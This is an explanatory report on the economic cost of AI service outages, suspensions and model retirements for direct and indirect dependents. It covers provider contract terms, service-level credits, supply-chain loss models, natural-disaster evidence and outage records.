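# Who depends on an AI service, and what its outage or shutdown costs them

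## Kinds of AI interruption and who bears the cost

Most organizations that use a large AI model rely on a provider, the company that runs the model and sells access to it over the internet. Other businesses build products on that access. When the access stops, their products stop working or get worse, and the people who rely on them lose time, money or care. Much of that loss falls on people who have no contract with the provider and may not know its name.

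A clinic might use a program that listens to each consultation and drafts a note for the doctor to correct and sign. The clinic buys the program from a software firm, but the program sends the transcript of each visit to another company's language model, which writes the draft. The patient also depends on this chain, because their referral goes out once the doctor has signed the note. Such chains exist. In an announcement quoted by Digital Health Insights, OpenAI named Abridge, Ambience and EliseAI as companies building healthcare tools on its technology, including tools for automated clinical documentation.

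The firm's program reaches the model through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format for requests between programs. The provider and the firm may both rent their computers from a cloud host, a company such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) that runs data centers for other businesses. Some hosts also sell access to AI models, as AWS does through Bedrock. Each request specifies a model version, a particular release that the firm has tested and the provider will eventually withdraw.

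The software firm is a direct dependent because it buys from the provider, and the clinic is an indirect dependent because it buys from the firm. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow for this arrangement by letting a customer use the model to power products for "its own customers and end users", and OpenAI's services agreement grants much the same right. But the provider bills the firm and doesn't need to know that the clinic exists. The clinic, in turn, may not know about the provider or the provider's cloud host. Yogesh Badwe, the security chief of the software company Druva, described "a cascading dependency of vendors on each other" in Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Cloud Outage Exposes Corporate Risk of Vendor Dependency* (2025).

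### Outages, suspensions and retirements

An interruption is any period in which a service is unavailable. How much it harms people depends a good deal on its cause, which usually determines how much warning they get and how long they expect to wait.

An outage is an unintended interruption caused by a fault or an overload. It comes without notice, but engineers start repairs at once, so it normally ends within hours. The AWS failure of October 20, 2025 lasted 15 hours, which is long for an outage, and disrupted at least hundreds of companies, including the stockbroker Robinhood and the software company Salesforce. In the clinic, an outage mostly takes up doctors' time, because they have to type the notes themselves or save the recordings for the program to process in the evening. The delay does little harm unless the work is urgent, as when a patient needs discharge papers at noon. The main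 decision is whether to switch to a fallback (another model, another supplier or a manual process). Aimee Cardwell, a former security chief of UnitedHealth Group, told Bloomberg Government that a company would need to switch if an outage ran past 12 hours, but that she was not sure switching was worth the money for a four-hour outage.

A suspension is a deliberate interruption with little or no notice, and the published contracts give providers several grounds for one. Anthropic may suspend access if it reasonably believes that its services are at risk, that the law prohibits supplying the customer, or that doing so would become materially more expensive. It may also suspend access if the customer "or any User" breaks Anthropic's rules, so misuse at one clinic could in principle cut off a software firm and every other clinic the firm serves. It may do the same if one of its own vendors cuts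 it off, in which case the vendor made the original decision. OpenAI may suspend access if the law requires it, the customer has violated the agreement, or a security emergency makes it necessary, and it may skip prior notice to the extent reasonably necessary.

A suspension is awkward for those who depend on the service because it ends when somebody changes their mind or a legal obstacle goes away, not when repairs are finished. On the first day nobody can say when that will be, as customers of two Claude models found in June 2026. Cardwell's calculation requires an estimate of how long the suspension will last. Without one, a firm can pay for a switch that turns out to be unnecessary, or wait weeks for the service to return.

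Retirement is the planned, permanent withdrawal of a model or an interface, normally with notice. The loss is mostly labor. The firm has to pick a replacement, rewrite its instructions to the model, test the new drafts against the old ones and perhaps persuade the clinic that the notes are still reliable. If the firm reads the notice and finishes this work in time, the clinic loses no working hours. If it misses the date, the effect is much like an outage, except that waiting will not restore the service. Customers may also have little time to decide. When an update materially reduces what its service can do, OpenAI notifies the customer by email, and the customer then has five business days to decide whether to leave, on thirty days' notice.

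### The provider's loss and the external cost

The provider also loses from an interruption. Customers who pay by use owe nothing for the hours when they send no requests, and some contracts require the provider to give money back. Reputation probably matters more than either. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) called reliability "possibly a critical differentiator" when enterprises choose an AI supplier. But some of the missing revenue is only delayed, because the software firm will send the stored transcripts once the service returns. Customers who paid in advance may also have paid for the downtime. Fees under OpenAI's agreement, for example, are non-refundable except where the law or the agreement itself provides otherwise.

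The external cost is the part of the loss that falls on others and that the provider does not compensate. In the clinic's case it includes the doctors' extra hours, the patients' delays, the software firm's engineering time and whatever business the firm loses when clinics get annoyed with it. Compensation does not make any of this smaller. It moves a dollar of loss from the dependent to the provider and leaves the total where it was, so adding a provider's refunds to its customers' full losses would count the same money twice. (How to total the losses along a chain is a matter for the economic models.)

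The cost to the software firm, which depends on the provider directly, is arguably not external in the economist's sense. The firm signed a contract that limited what the provider would pay for, and it presumably got a lower price in return. It also knows far better than the provider what an hour of downtime would do to its business, so it is better placed to decide how much to spend on a fallback. This argument is weaker for the clinic, which accepted the software firm's terms and possibly never saw the provider's, and it does not apply to the patient. Some of those who signed also had little choice. Melissa Ventrone, a lawyer quoted by Bloomberg Government, said of AWS that a customer's ability to negotiate better terms is "probably pretty limited, unless you're also a giant company."

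### What the contracts pay

A service-level agreement is a supplier's promise about how much of the time its service will work. If the supplier misses the target, the customer gets a service credit, which is a discount on a later bill. Two large hosts, Google and AWS, publish such agreements for AI models. Google's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement* sets a monthly uptime target of 99.5% for most models, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023) sets a threshold of 99.9%. The hours in the table assume the service is completely down for part of a 30-day month.

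| Uptime in the month | Time down | Credit from Google | Credit from AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% or more | up to 43 minutes | none | none |
| 99.5% to 99.9% | 43 minutes to 3.6 hours | none | 10% of the bill |
| 99.0% to 99.5% | 3.6 to 7.2 hours | 10% | 10% |
| 95.0% to 99.0% | 7.2 to 36 hours | 25% | 25% |
| under 95.0% | more than 36 hours | 50% | 100% |

In both agreements, the credit is ordinarily the customer's only remedy, and the customer has to request it and submit logs that document the failure. Google counts downtime only when more than 5% of requests fail for at least five consecutive minutes, so a service that fails and recovers every few minutes can be recorded as having 100% uptime. AWS treats any five-minute interval in which the customer sent no requests as fully available, so a firm that moves all its traffic to a fallback during an outage reduces its own claim.

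Customers who buy directly from the model's developer may get no such promise. According to Anthropic's *Service tiers*, ordinary API requests get "best-effort availability". Anthropic no longer sells its higher tier, which has a 99.5% uptime target. Organizations with existing commitments can still use that tier, but it does not cover newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. According to figures cited by Uptime Institute, the Claude API was available about 99.05% of the time over the 90 days to late April 2026, which amounts to about 20 hours of disruption. In late August, Anthropic reported 99.46% for the previous 90 days. A month at either level would qualify for a 10% credit under Google's schedule, but Anthropic's best-effort tier has no uptime target.

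OpenAI offers small customers similar terms and big customers better ones. Its help page *Is there an SLA for latency guarantees on the various engines?* says the company "will be publishing SLAs". *Scale Tier for API Customers* offers a 99.9% uptime agreement to enterprise customers who pay upfront for reserved capacity on one dedicated model version. Enterprise contracts may also give credits for slow responses, but OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* rules out any response-time agreement for customers who use GPT-6 Astra in that mode.

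Apart from the credits, Anthropic and OpenAI both cap their general liability to a customer at the fees it paid over the previous twelve months, and both exclude lost profits. Anthropic also excludes the cost of buying a substitute. The tracking site ConductAtlas found the cap and the lost-profits exclusion still in place in the January 2026 version of OpenAI's terms. The exclusions probably reduce what a software firm can recover more than the cap does. Lost business and the price of a replacement are most of what an interruption costs such a firm, and excluding them may leave little for the cap to limit. OpenAI lifts both limits for gross negligence or willful misconduct. Anthropic's standard terms have no such exception, though local law may supply one.

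The credit for an outage can be far smaller than the loss. *Berta, an Open-Source, Modular AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a price range for commercial scribes that starts at $99. Apart from that price, the figures in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose the clinic pays $99 a month for each of its ten doctors, or $990 in all, and the software firm spends $200 of that on calls to the model. The model then goes down for eight hours on a working day. Uptime for the month is 98.9%, so on either schedule in the table the firm gets a credit of 25% of $200, or $50. Each doctor sees 20 patients that day and spends five extra minutes on every note. That adds up to almost 17 hours of doctors' time, which at $120 an hour costs $2,000, forty times the credit. If the program saves only one minute a note, the loss is still $400.

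How the credit compares with the loss also depends on when the outage happens. An eight-hour outage overnight earns the same $50 credit and costs the clinic nothing. A three-hour outage on a busy morning costs it about $750 but earns no credit under Google's schedule, because uptime stays above 99.5%. A customer with no urgent work may therefore come out slightly ahead, but credits have very little to do with losses. A credit is a fraction of the service's price, and customers buy a service because it is worth more to them than its price. The clinic's credit is a fraction of a still smaller sum, the part of its payment that reached the provider.

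The $50 may not reach the clinic. If the clinic buys through a reseller, Google pays the credit to the reseller. Firms further down the chain write their own agreements, and many exclude failures that start with their suppliers. CometAPI, which sells access to AI models, promises 99.9% uptime for its own gateway in *SLA & Service Availability*, but counts only downtime from causes within its control. Sanity, an ordinary software business, excludes "third-party system interruptions" in its *Service Level Agreement*. AssemblyAI, a speech-recognition company, is an exception. It promises 99.9% in *What is your API Uptime SLA?* and accepts that it has to allow for AWS's own uptime terms when working out that figure. Firms have an understandable reason to be reluctant, since one that needs both a model available 99.5% of the time and a host available 99.9% of the time can expect about 99.4% at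 best if the two fail independently, even without any mistakes of its own. Insurance covers some of the losses, but policies typically have a waiting period before they cover a supplier's failure, and a short outage can be over by then.

Customers are owed even less for suspensions than for outages. AWS excludes from its uptime promise any suspension it makes under its customer agreement, and Anthropic accepts no liability for losses its suspensions cause customers. The grounds Anthropic lists for suspension do not obviously include a danger the model poses to outsiders, but a company that offers its service "as available" has hardly promised to keep any one model running. A provider that switched off a dangerous model might owe its customers next to nothing, while they and their own customers bore nearly all the losses.

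*Mapping the unknown* (Alfi and Cone, 2026), a commentary from the consultancy Oxford Economics, concludes that nobody knows the total external cost of AI failures in general, because nobody tracks such incidents consistently. It is unclear whether knowing the external cost would help or hinder a decision by a provider or government to switch off a dangerous model. Heavy dependence may itself discourage a shutdown, and a published estimate could add to that pressure. The estimate could also help people prepare, so that the shutdown costs less.

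## Economic models of how a lost service spreads through supply chains

Any estimate of the external cost has to add up losses along chains like the one from provider to software firm to clinic. Lost sales are the easiest figure to find, but adding them counts some losses twice. Suppose a software firm with no costs of its own sells a clinic $300 of software a day, and the clinic uses it to provide $1,000 of care. A day without the software costs the two businesses $1,300 in sales, but the clinic saves the $300 it would have paid the firm, so their combined loss is only $1,000. Adding up lost value added, which is an organization's sales minus what it pays for inputs, gives this correct total, with $300 lost at the firm and $700 at the clinic. The total would be the same if the clinic had paid in advance, but the clinic would lose the whole $1,000 and the firm would lose nothing.

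### A formula for the loss

For one dependent, the loss from an interruption is roughly

loss = V × D × H × (1 − F) × (1 − M) + S

where V is the dependent's value added per hour, D is the share of its work that needs the service, H is the number of hours lost, F is the share of the affected work that a fallback covers, M is the share of the remaining work that the dependent makes up later, and S is any one-off cost of switching. The external cost is the sum of these losses over all dependents, direct and indirect, minus whatever the provider pays in compensation.

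The table applies the formula to four invented firms during an eight-hour interruption, assuming none pays a switching cost. Firms A, B and C buy from the provider. The fourth buys from C, and a tenth of its work needs the part of C's product that runs on the model.

| Firm | V (per hour) | D | F | M | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50,000 | 60% | 0% | 50% | $120,000 |
| B | $80,000 | 50% | 75% | 80% | $16,000 |
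| C | $20,000 | 90% | 0% | 0% | $144,000 |
| C's customer | $100,000 | 10% | 0% | 0% | $80,000 |
| Total | | | | | $360,000 |

Firm B has $320,000 of work that needs the service during those eight hours. Its fallback handles three quarters of that work, and B makes up all but $16,000 of the remaining $80,000 in the following days. Firm C is a quarter of B's size but loses nine times as much. C's customer loses $80,000, although it never dealt with the provider. If the provider gave the three direct customers $2,000 in credits, the external cost would be $358,000.

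Now suppose that B's fallback is a second model on the same cloud host as the first, and that the host failed. B then loses $64,000 and the total rises to $408,000. If surveyed before the outage, B's managers would have said the company was well prepared.

A firm can limit its losses by paying the switching cost. After allowing for what it makes up later, A loses $15,000 an hour. If moving to another model costs $60,000 and takes effect at once, switching saves money only when the interruption lasts longer than four hours. A should therefore switch at the start of an eight-hour interruption and wait out a two-hour one, if it can tell early enough how long the interruption will last.

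D can be much smaller than the share of work that uses the service. In the clinic example, every consultation used the program, but the ten doctors lost only about 17 of their 80 hours by working without it, so D was about 21%. AI services often speed up work that people can do without them, so counting all the work that uses a model as work that needs it will badly overstate the loss.

Errors in the formula's inputs also multiply, so if D, 1 − F and 1 − M could each be wrong by a factor of two, the answer could be wrong by a factor of eight. The formula overstates the loss to the economy when A loses a sale to a rival, because the rival gains most of what A loses. It can also understate losses, because making up work later may mean paying overtime, and value added doesn't measure effects such as a patient waiting an extra day for a referral.

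The main difficulty, though, is the fourth row of the table, which requires working out how C's lost output reduces its customer's output, and then the output of that customer's customers. Economists have several models for this, which differ mainly in how easily a firm can do without an input.

### Fixed recipes

Wassily Leontief's input-output analysis starts from a table of what each industry buys from every other industry. In its strictest form, it assumes that each industry needs its inputs in fixed proportions. A bakery that needs one sack of flour and one hour of oven time for each batch of bread can bake only half as much with half the flour, however much oven time it has. Output equals the smallest amount that any one input allows, so more of one input cannot make up for a shortage of another.

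Engineers who study power grids and other infrastructure use a related tool called an inoperability model. Each industry has an inoperability between 0 (working normally) and 1 (stopped), and a table of coefficients gives how much of one industry stops when another stops completely. Suppose an AI service goes down entirely. Software firms depend on it with a coefficient of 0.3, while clinics depend on it with a coefficient of 0.05 and on software firms with a coefficient of 0.2. The software firms' inoperability is then 0.3, and the clinics' is 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.11. More than half of the clinics' loss reaches them through their software suppliers, so a survey that asked clinics only about their own AI subscriptions would miss it.

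These models are easy to run because governments publish the tables. They assume that nobody substitutes anything, which is reasonable for the first hours of a failure but becomes less so with time. They also treat every firm in an industry as the average firm. *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks* (Diem, Borsos and colleagues, 2021) showed how misleading that can be. It used value-added-tax records to reconstruct who sold to whom among 91,595 Hungarian firms, then simulated three shocks to makers of electronic components. The first cut the output of all 69 makers by 18%, the second shut down a single firm, and the third cut a different firm's output by 59%.

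All three shocks removed the same amount of output from the industry, so an industry-level model would predict identical effects. But in the simulation, the two single-firm shocks affected very different parts of the economy. Two component makers picked at random had a 56% chance of sharing no supplying industry and an 85% chance of sharing no customer industry. An official table would have the same problem with an AI provider, because it would average the provider's customers with those of other firms in a broad category of computing services.

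### Why a cheap input can matter

A software firm may spend very little on calls to a model compared with its other costs. Hulten's theorem (1978), an influential result in economics, suggests that losing such an input should hardly matter. The theorem applies to an efficient economy in which one producer becomes slightly less productive. The percentage fall in the whole economy's productivity equals the percentage fall at that producer multiplied by the producer's sales as a share of GDP, regardless of who buys from whom. If an industry with sales worth 0.5% of GDP becomes 10% less productive, the whole economy's productivity falls by 0.05%.

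The reasoning behind the theorem is that a sensible firm keeps buying more of a service until the last dollar it spends brings in about a dollar. If it loses a little of the service, it gives up the least valuable uses first, and those were worth about what it paid for them. If A, B and C together pay the provider $1,000 an hour, extending this reasoning from a small loss to a complete outage gives a cost of about $8,000 for eight hours. The formula gave $360,000, which is 45 times as much.

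The gap arises because an outage also takes away the most valuable uses. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, illustrated this with Walmart and electricity production, which each have sales of roughly 4% of US GDP. Hulten's theorem implies that a large shock to either would do the same damage, which hardly anyone would believe. They proved that the theorem is only a first approximation, accurate for small shocks. How inaccurate it is for large shocks depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers replace one input with another. The elasticity ranges from zero, where buyers need inputs in fixed proportions, to very high values, where the inputs are interchangeable.

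The simplest economy in their paper shows how much this number matters. Goods go straight to households, and workers cannot move between industries. If a good with a share w of total spending falls to a fraction A of its normal supply, output relative to normal is

Y = [w × A^((θ − 1)/θ) + (1 − w)]^(θ/(θ − 1))

where θ is the elasticity. The table works this out for a good that accounts for 1% of spending and loses half its supply.

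| Elasticity of substitution | Fall in total output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 1.0% |
| 0.2 | 3.4% |
| 0.1 | 18% |
| 0 (fixed recipe) | 50% |

At an elasticity of 1, the theorem's approximation is exact. As the elasticity falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the predicted loss goes from modest to catastrophic. This makes the model difficult to apply to AI, since it would be hard to measure the elasticity precisely enough to tell those two values apart. The equation also breaks down for a complete outage. When A is zero, total output falls to zero for any elasticity of 1 or less, which is absurd because most firms operated without AI a few years ago. A model of a full AI outage needs a limit on how much work can stop, which D provides in the formula.

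Baqaee and Farhi also fitted a fuller model to 88 US industries. They used earlier estimates to set the elasticity of substitution between inputs from different industries at 0.001, which means that each industry uses these inputs in almost fixed proportions. In this model, a large negative shock to oil and gas did more damage than an equal shock to retail trade, although the two industries have similar sales.

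They then looked at the oil crises of the 1970s, when the price of a barrel of crude rose from $3.50 in 1972 to a peak of $37 in 1980. Holding oil's share of spending fixed, as Hulten's theorem does, gives a loss of 0.23% of world output. But as oil became scarce, buyers spent a much larger share of their money on it, which showed how badly they needed it. Averaging the shares before and after the shock raises the estimate to 0.61%. This method doesn't require guessing elasticities, but it is little help with an AI outage, because the provider's list price doesn't jump when its servers fail and so there is no rise in spending to infer the damage from.

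According to their paper, different industries' products tend to be hard to substitute for each other, but firms within an industry can often replace one another. When other firms can replace one that fails, the damage is smaller than Hulten's theorem implies. The theorem may therefore overstate the loss if one AI provider stops and its rivals can take over the work, but it probably understates the loss by a wide margin if all the providers stop together.

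### Hubs and the firms that depend on them

Acemoglu, Carvalho and colleagues (2012), in *The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, showed that trouble in a single industry can noticeably change an economy's total output when some industries supply many more customers than others do. Economists had long assumed that the troubles of single firms or industries would average out. If an economy has 100 equal industries with independent ups and downs of 10%, total output fluctuates by about 1%, and with 10,000 such industries by only 0.1%. This averaging can fail because a shock to a major supplier reaches many industries at once, and gains elsewhere are too small to cancel it. They found that the effect depends on the inequality between suppliers and is unrelated to how sparse the links between industries are.

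The leading AI providers look much like hubs, since a few companies supply software firms in almost every industry. But this paper assumes an elasticity of exactly 1, which makes a supplier's importance depend entirely on its sales. A hub that everyone needed but that charged almost nothing would look unimportant. The paper therefore gives a good reason to worry about concentration, but its model is poorly suited to measuring the damage from losing a cheap service.

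Diem and colleagues measured importance more directly, by simulating the removal of each Hungarian firm from the network in turn. When a firm stops, its customers lose an input and cut their output, which hurts their own customers. Its suppliers lose a buyer and cut back too. The simulation repeats these steps until output stops changing, counting only the larger of each firm's losses from missing inputs and missing demand. The removed firm's economic systemic risk index is the share of the whole network's output lost by the end. The model assumes that nobody replaces the removed firm, but it treats other firms as easier to replace if they have a small share of their market.

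The results were extremely uneven. The failure of any one of 32 firms would affect about 23% of the economy's output, while 99.8% of firms had an index below 1%. Size was a poor guide to risk among these 32 firms, since the largest had thousands of times the trade of the smallest. About two thirds of them formed a core that supplied each other with critical inputs, so if one failed, the rest would fail too. The others, many of them small, supplied this core. They would have posed little risk with different customers, and some would be harmless if a second firm supplied the same part. The group also changed quickly, with only 20 of the 32 riskiest firms in 2016 still in it a year later.

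The index rests on an assumption that nearly rules out finding an obscure service provider, such as an AI company, that could halt a large part of the economy. Diem and colleagues divided inputs into essential ones, which production requires in fixed proportions, and non-essential ones, whose loss reduces output only in proportion to their share of spending. In their main scenario, manufacturers' inputs from other physical producers are essential. Inputs from service firms are not, and service firms have no essential inputs. This is a sensible rule for most of the Hungarian economy in 2017, since a tire maker can do without consultants for a while but not without rubber. But if the clinic's software accounts for 1% of its spending, then under this rule losing it reduces the clinic's output by about 1%, which is much the same as judging the software by its price. All 32 of the riskiest firms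 were physical producers, as one would expect from these assumptions.

Diem and colleagues also ran a version in which every input was essential. The riskiest group grew to 66 firms, each affecting about 42% of output. They call this version unrealistic and use it as an upper bound. When every input was non-essential, the group of extremely risky firms disappeared. A sensible figure for an AI provider would lie between those cases, depending on how many dependents cannot work without the model. Tax records don't show this number. Diem and colleagues suggest large surveys that ask firms how badly they would suffer without particular inputs.

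The index has two further limitations when applied to AI. It weights firms by sales rather than value added, so 23% of output does not translate directly into 23% of GDP. The Hungarian data also leave out imports, so an American AI company that served half the country's software firms would not appear in the network.

### Natural disasters as tests

The results of these models differ so much that evidence from real failures is valuable. Comparing firms that lost a supplier with firms that did not can be misleading, because badly run firms may choose bad suppliers. Natural disasters avoid this problem because they hit some suppliers and not others for reasons unrelated to the customer's management.

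Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), in *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, studied 41 US disasters, from the eruption of Mount St. Helens in 1980 to the Colorado floods of 2013. Each caused at least $1 billion in damage and lasted less than 30 days. Listed US companies must name any customer that accounts for more than 10% of their sales, so the two economists could link suppliers to 2,051 customer firms. They compared sales growth at customers whose supplier was headquartered in a county hit by a disaster with sales growth at other firms. To make sure the disaster had not also hit the customer, they dropped pairs of firms with headquarters less than 300 miles apart. They found no effect when a disaster struck a customer's former or future supplier.

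When a supplier was disrupted, its customers' sales growth fell by 2 to 3 percentage points, compared with average growth of about 10%. The suppliers' own growth had fallen by around 4 points, and their products made up only about 2.5% of the customers' cost of goods sold. If losses were proportional to spending, the customers' growth should have fallen by about 0.1 points. Barrot and Sauvagnat think 2.5% probably understates the suppliers' importance, but even allowing for that, the actual loss was many times larger than expected from the price of the missing inputs. Their results fit a model in which the elasticity of substitution between suppliers is close to zero.

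The damage came mostly from suppliers that were hard to replace. Barrot and Sauvagnat called a supplier "specific" if it made differentiated goods, spent heavily on research or held many patents. A disaster at a specific supplier cut the customer's sales growth by 3 to 5 percentage points, depending on the measure. The effect of a disaster at a non-specific supplier was 2 points or less and usually indistinguishable from zero. Growth also fell by about 4 points at the customer's remaining suppliers, presumably because a firm that lacks one part has less use for the others.

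Sales growth did not overshoot in later quarters, so customers seem to have lost most of these sales for good. That would put M near zero in the formula. Stock prices support this reading. Customers lost about 1% of their market value on average, and a mere delay in sales should have cost shareholders very little.

Barrot and Sauvagnat estimated that, in total, suppliers lost $246 billion in sales and their customers lost $580 billion, or $2.40 for each dollar the suppliers lost. Multiplying an AI provider's lost revenue by 2.4 would not give the external cost of an outage, because sales figures involve double counting that value added avoids, and because the ratio comes from a sample of listed companies in which the customers were much larger than their suppliers.

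Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) followed losses further along the supply chain after Japan's March 2011 earthquake, which led to a tsunami and the Fukushima nuclear accident. A credit-reporting agency had recorded the main suppliers and customers of about 750,000 Japanese firms the year before, and some 21,000 of those firms had headquarters in the disaster area. The economists compared firms by how many business links separated them from firms in that area.

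| Relation to a firm in the disaster area | Fall in sales growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Customer | 3.8 |
| Supplier | 3.1 |
| Customer's customer | 2.8 |
| Supplier's supplier | 2.1 |

The effect faded slowly along the supply chain. A firm two steps downstream lost almost three quarters as much growth as a direct customer. If AI interruptions spread at all like this, an estimate that counts only the provider's direct customers will miss a good part of the total loss.

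The four worst-hit prefectures produced 4.6% of Japan's output. Based on that share alone, the disaster would have cut national growth by about 0.1 percentage points. Carvalho and colleagues fitted a model to the data and estimated a fall of 0.47 points. When they removed the business links between the disaster area and the rest of the country, the model gave a fall of 0.21 points, so more than half of the estimated damage depended on those links.

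The American and Japanese studies differ on how easily firms can substitute one supplier's inputs for another's. Carvalho and colleagues estimated that inputs from different firms in Japan were weak substitutes, with an elasticity slightly above 1, while the US results suggest a value near zero. The time span of the data may partly explain the difference. The Japanese data are annual, and a year is long enough to find another supplier. In an early version of the study, Carvalho and colleagues reported that firms with partners in the affected areas tended to form new business relationships. Barrot and Sauvagnat's US data are quarterly, so they show more of the period before firms replace their suppliers. Losses still spread widely in Japan, which suggests that being able to replace a supplier eventually does not protect a firm very well in the meantime.

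### How far the results apply to AI

Barrot and Sauvagnat wrote on the economics website VoxEU that their results plausibly extend to other troubles at a single firm, such as strikes and changes of management. An AI outage resembles these in some ways. Its cause has nothing to do with the customer, and the customer has often built its product around what the supplier provides. The more work a software firm has put into fitting its product to one version of a model, the more that model resembles a specific input in the US study's sense.

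But that study's measures of specificity would probably be misleading if applied to AI. A leading AI provider would count as highly specific because it sells a differentiated product and spends heavily on research, yet its rivals sell models that accept similar requests and do many of the same jobs. A firm that has prepared to switch can redirect its requests in minutes, whereas a car maker whose supplier has flooded may wait months for new parts. An unprepared firm might need days or weeks of testing, particularly in medicine. How hard a model is to replace therefore depends as much on the customer's preparation as on the model, so two clinics with the same software could have very different values of F.

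The difference in length is more serious. Eight hours is about 1.5% of the working time in a quarter, so an interruption that short would hardly show in quarterly sales even if a firm lost all its output during it. The finding that customers never recovered their lost sales comes from disruptions that held down suppliers' growth for several quarters, so it is better evidence about a suspension of several months than about an ordinary outage. After a short outage, many dependents can work through the backlog the next morning, but we would need data from real AI outages to know how much of it they clear.

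Another difference is that suppliers of goods can hold inventories, which delay the effects of a disruption. In the US study, customers of suppliers with large inventories were affected by the disaster about three months later than others were. A clinic cannot stock draft notes for patients it has not yet seen, so an AI outage affects dependents immediately. Saving the recordings to process later raises M, but the notes are still delayed.

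The disaster studies may also understate the losses from an outage at a single large AI provider. After an earthquake, firms outside the region can expand to fill the gap, but an AI outage hits dependents in every region at once. The 2017 cyberattack NotPetya is a closer comparison, because it spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to shipping lines and factories around the world. The rival that would have picked up firm A's lost sales may well rely on the same model and be unable to serve customers either.

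Fallbacks are similarly limited by spare capacity. Suppose, with invented figures, that one provider handles 40% of all requests and the others handle 60%, with enough spare computers to take on 10% more than they do now. If the large provider fails, the others can absorb requests equal to 6% of the original total, or only 15% of those the failed provider was handling. Even if every dependent had a tested fallback that worked perfectly in a small outage, most would find it overloaded in this one. An estimate that takes each firm's F from its experience of minor outages will therefore be too low for the interruptions that matter most. It will be lower still if the alternative providers tend to fail at the same time.

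## Outage records: how often AI services fail and whether they fail together

Records of past outages can supply H, the number of hours lost, and show whether the providers a dependent would switch to tend to fail at the same time. Most of these records come from status pages, where a provider announces a problem, lists the affected products and posts updates until it considers the problem solved. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6* (2026), a typical entry, lists three affected products and covers the incident from the start of the investigation at 13:58 UTC on February 25 to the end at 16:22. It doesn't include the cause or how many requests failed.

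Providers decide what to announce, so a long list of incidents may only mean that a company reports openly, as IsDown's *AI Systems Status Report* (2026) for February warned. The January edition counted 24 incidents at Anthropic and 14 at OpenAI, but none at DeepSeek, xAI or Google's Gemini. Anthropic's incidents added up to about 89 hours, or 12% of the month. Claude was almost certainly not down for that long, given that its API had about 99% uptime over the 90 days to late April. An incident can stay open while a small share of requests fails on one or two models, so incident hours can far exceed the hours of complete outage.

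User-report sites such as Downdetector collect reports from the public that a service isn't working, so they don't rely on providers to be candid about outages. The network-testing company Ookla analyzed 3.72 million US Downdetector reports from January 2025 to mid-April 2026, according to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026). Ookla looked for "high-signal" days, when a service drew more than ten times its median number of daily reports. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had 6 such days between them in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51.

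That jump probably exaggerates the decline in reliability. Ookla calculated each median over the whole period, and Claude's is low because it had almost no reports until mid-2025. As its users multiplied, fairly ordinary trouble could pass the threshold. Without Claude, the count still at least doubled, from at most six to twelve. ChatGPT has the opposite problem, because it draws so many complaints on a normal day that only a very large number stands out. It drew about 68,000 reports on December 2, 2025, yet had only two high-signal days in the following quarter. User reports also miss most people who depend on an AI service indirectly. A doctor whose note-writing program fails will probably complain to the software firm, without knowing which model the program uses.

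The best public sources on what causes failures are postmortems, the providers' own accounts of what went wrong, which vary widely in detail. After errors on March 26 and 27, 2026, Anthropic published three sentences, which Pingoru's *Anthropic incident* (2026) reproduces. A network fault had disrupted communication between parts of the system that serves the models, and engineers moved the work to healthy machines. In a much longer postmortem in September 2025, Anthropic explained three bugs that had intermittently made Claude's answers worse for weeks, a kind of failure that uptime figures don't capture. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, welcomed the detail and quoted the company's remark, "We don't typically share this level of technical detail about our infrastructure."

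Engineers inside a company can see much more about its outages than outsiders can. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) covers 156 severe incidents from April to June 2025 on a Microsoft platform that runs AI models. About 60% began in the inference engine, the software that loads a model and runs requests, and about 20% in infrastructure such as faulty machines. About 96% affected a single endpoint, an address that customers send requests to. If failures elsewhere are similar, most start and end inside one company's systems, and a rival's model would be a good fallback. But none of the incidents fell in Microsoft's two worst severity levels, and the worst failures are presumably the most likely to affect several companies.

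### The AIDA registry

Wu (2026) built the largest of these records, the AI Incident and Disruption Archive (*AIDA*). It covers 30 providers from January 2025 to October 2026 and draws on status pages, postmortems, archived web pages, outage trackers, news stories and developer forums. Companies often file several reports about one failure. For example, Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, opened 35 in consecutive hours during an outage of its Kimi models in July 2026. Wu merged reports that matched in time and in the components affected, which reduced 8,189 reports to 5,868 incidents.

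Only 3,085 of those incidents happened at the 17 companies that develop and serve their own models. Most of the others happened at the network company Cloudflare and three firms that provide access to blockchains, which Wu included for comparison. To find the failures most likely to interrupt software developers, Wu then kept only those that affected APIs or coding tools and lasted between 1 and 24 hours. That left 709 disruptions, totaling 2,586.5 hours.

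| Provider | All incidents | Disruptions of 1 to 24 hours | Total hours | Average hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 727 | 303 | 838.2 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | 650 | 175 | 887.0 | 5.1 |
| xAI | 196 | 61 | 234.4 | 3.8 |
| Google | 97 | 37 | 217.7 | 5.9 |
| Other 13 | 1,415 | 133 | 409.2 | 3.1 |
| All 17 | 3,085 | 709 | 2,586.5 | 3.6 |

Anthropic had many more disruptions than OpenAI, but OpenAI's lasted longer and added up to slightly more time. At least one of the 17 companies was having a disruption about one-seventh of the time. These totals come from the companies' own status pages, so Google's low count may partly reflect what Google chooses to announce. A disruption that affected a few requests also counts the same as one that stopped everything.

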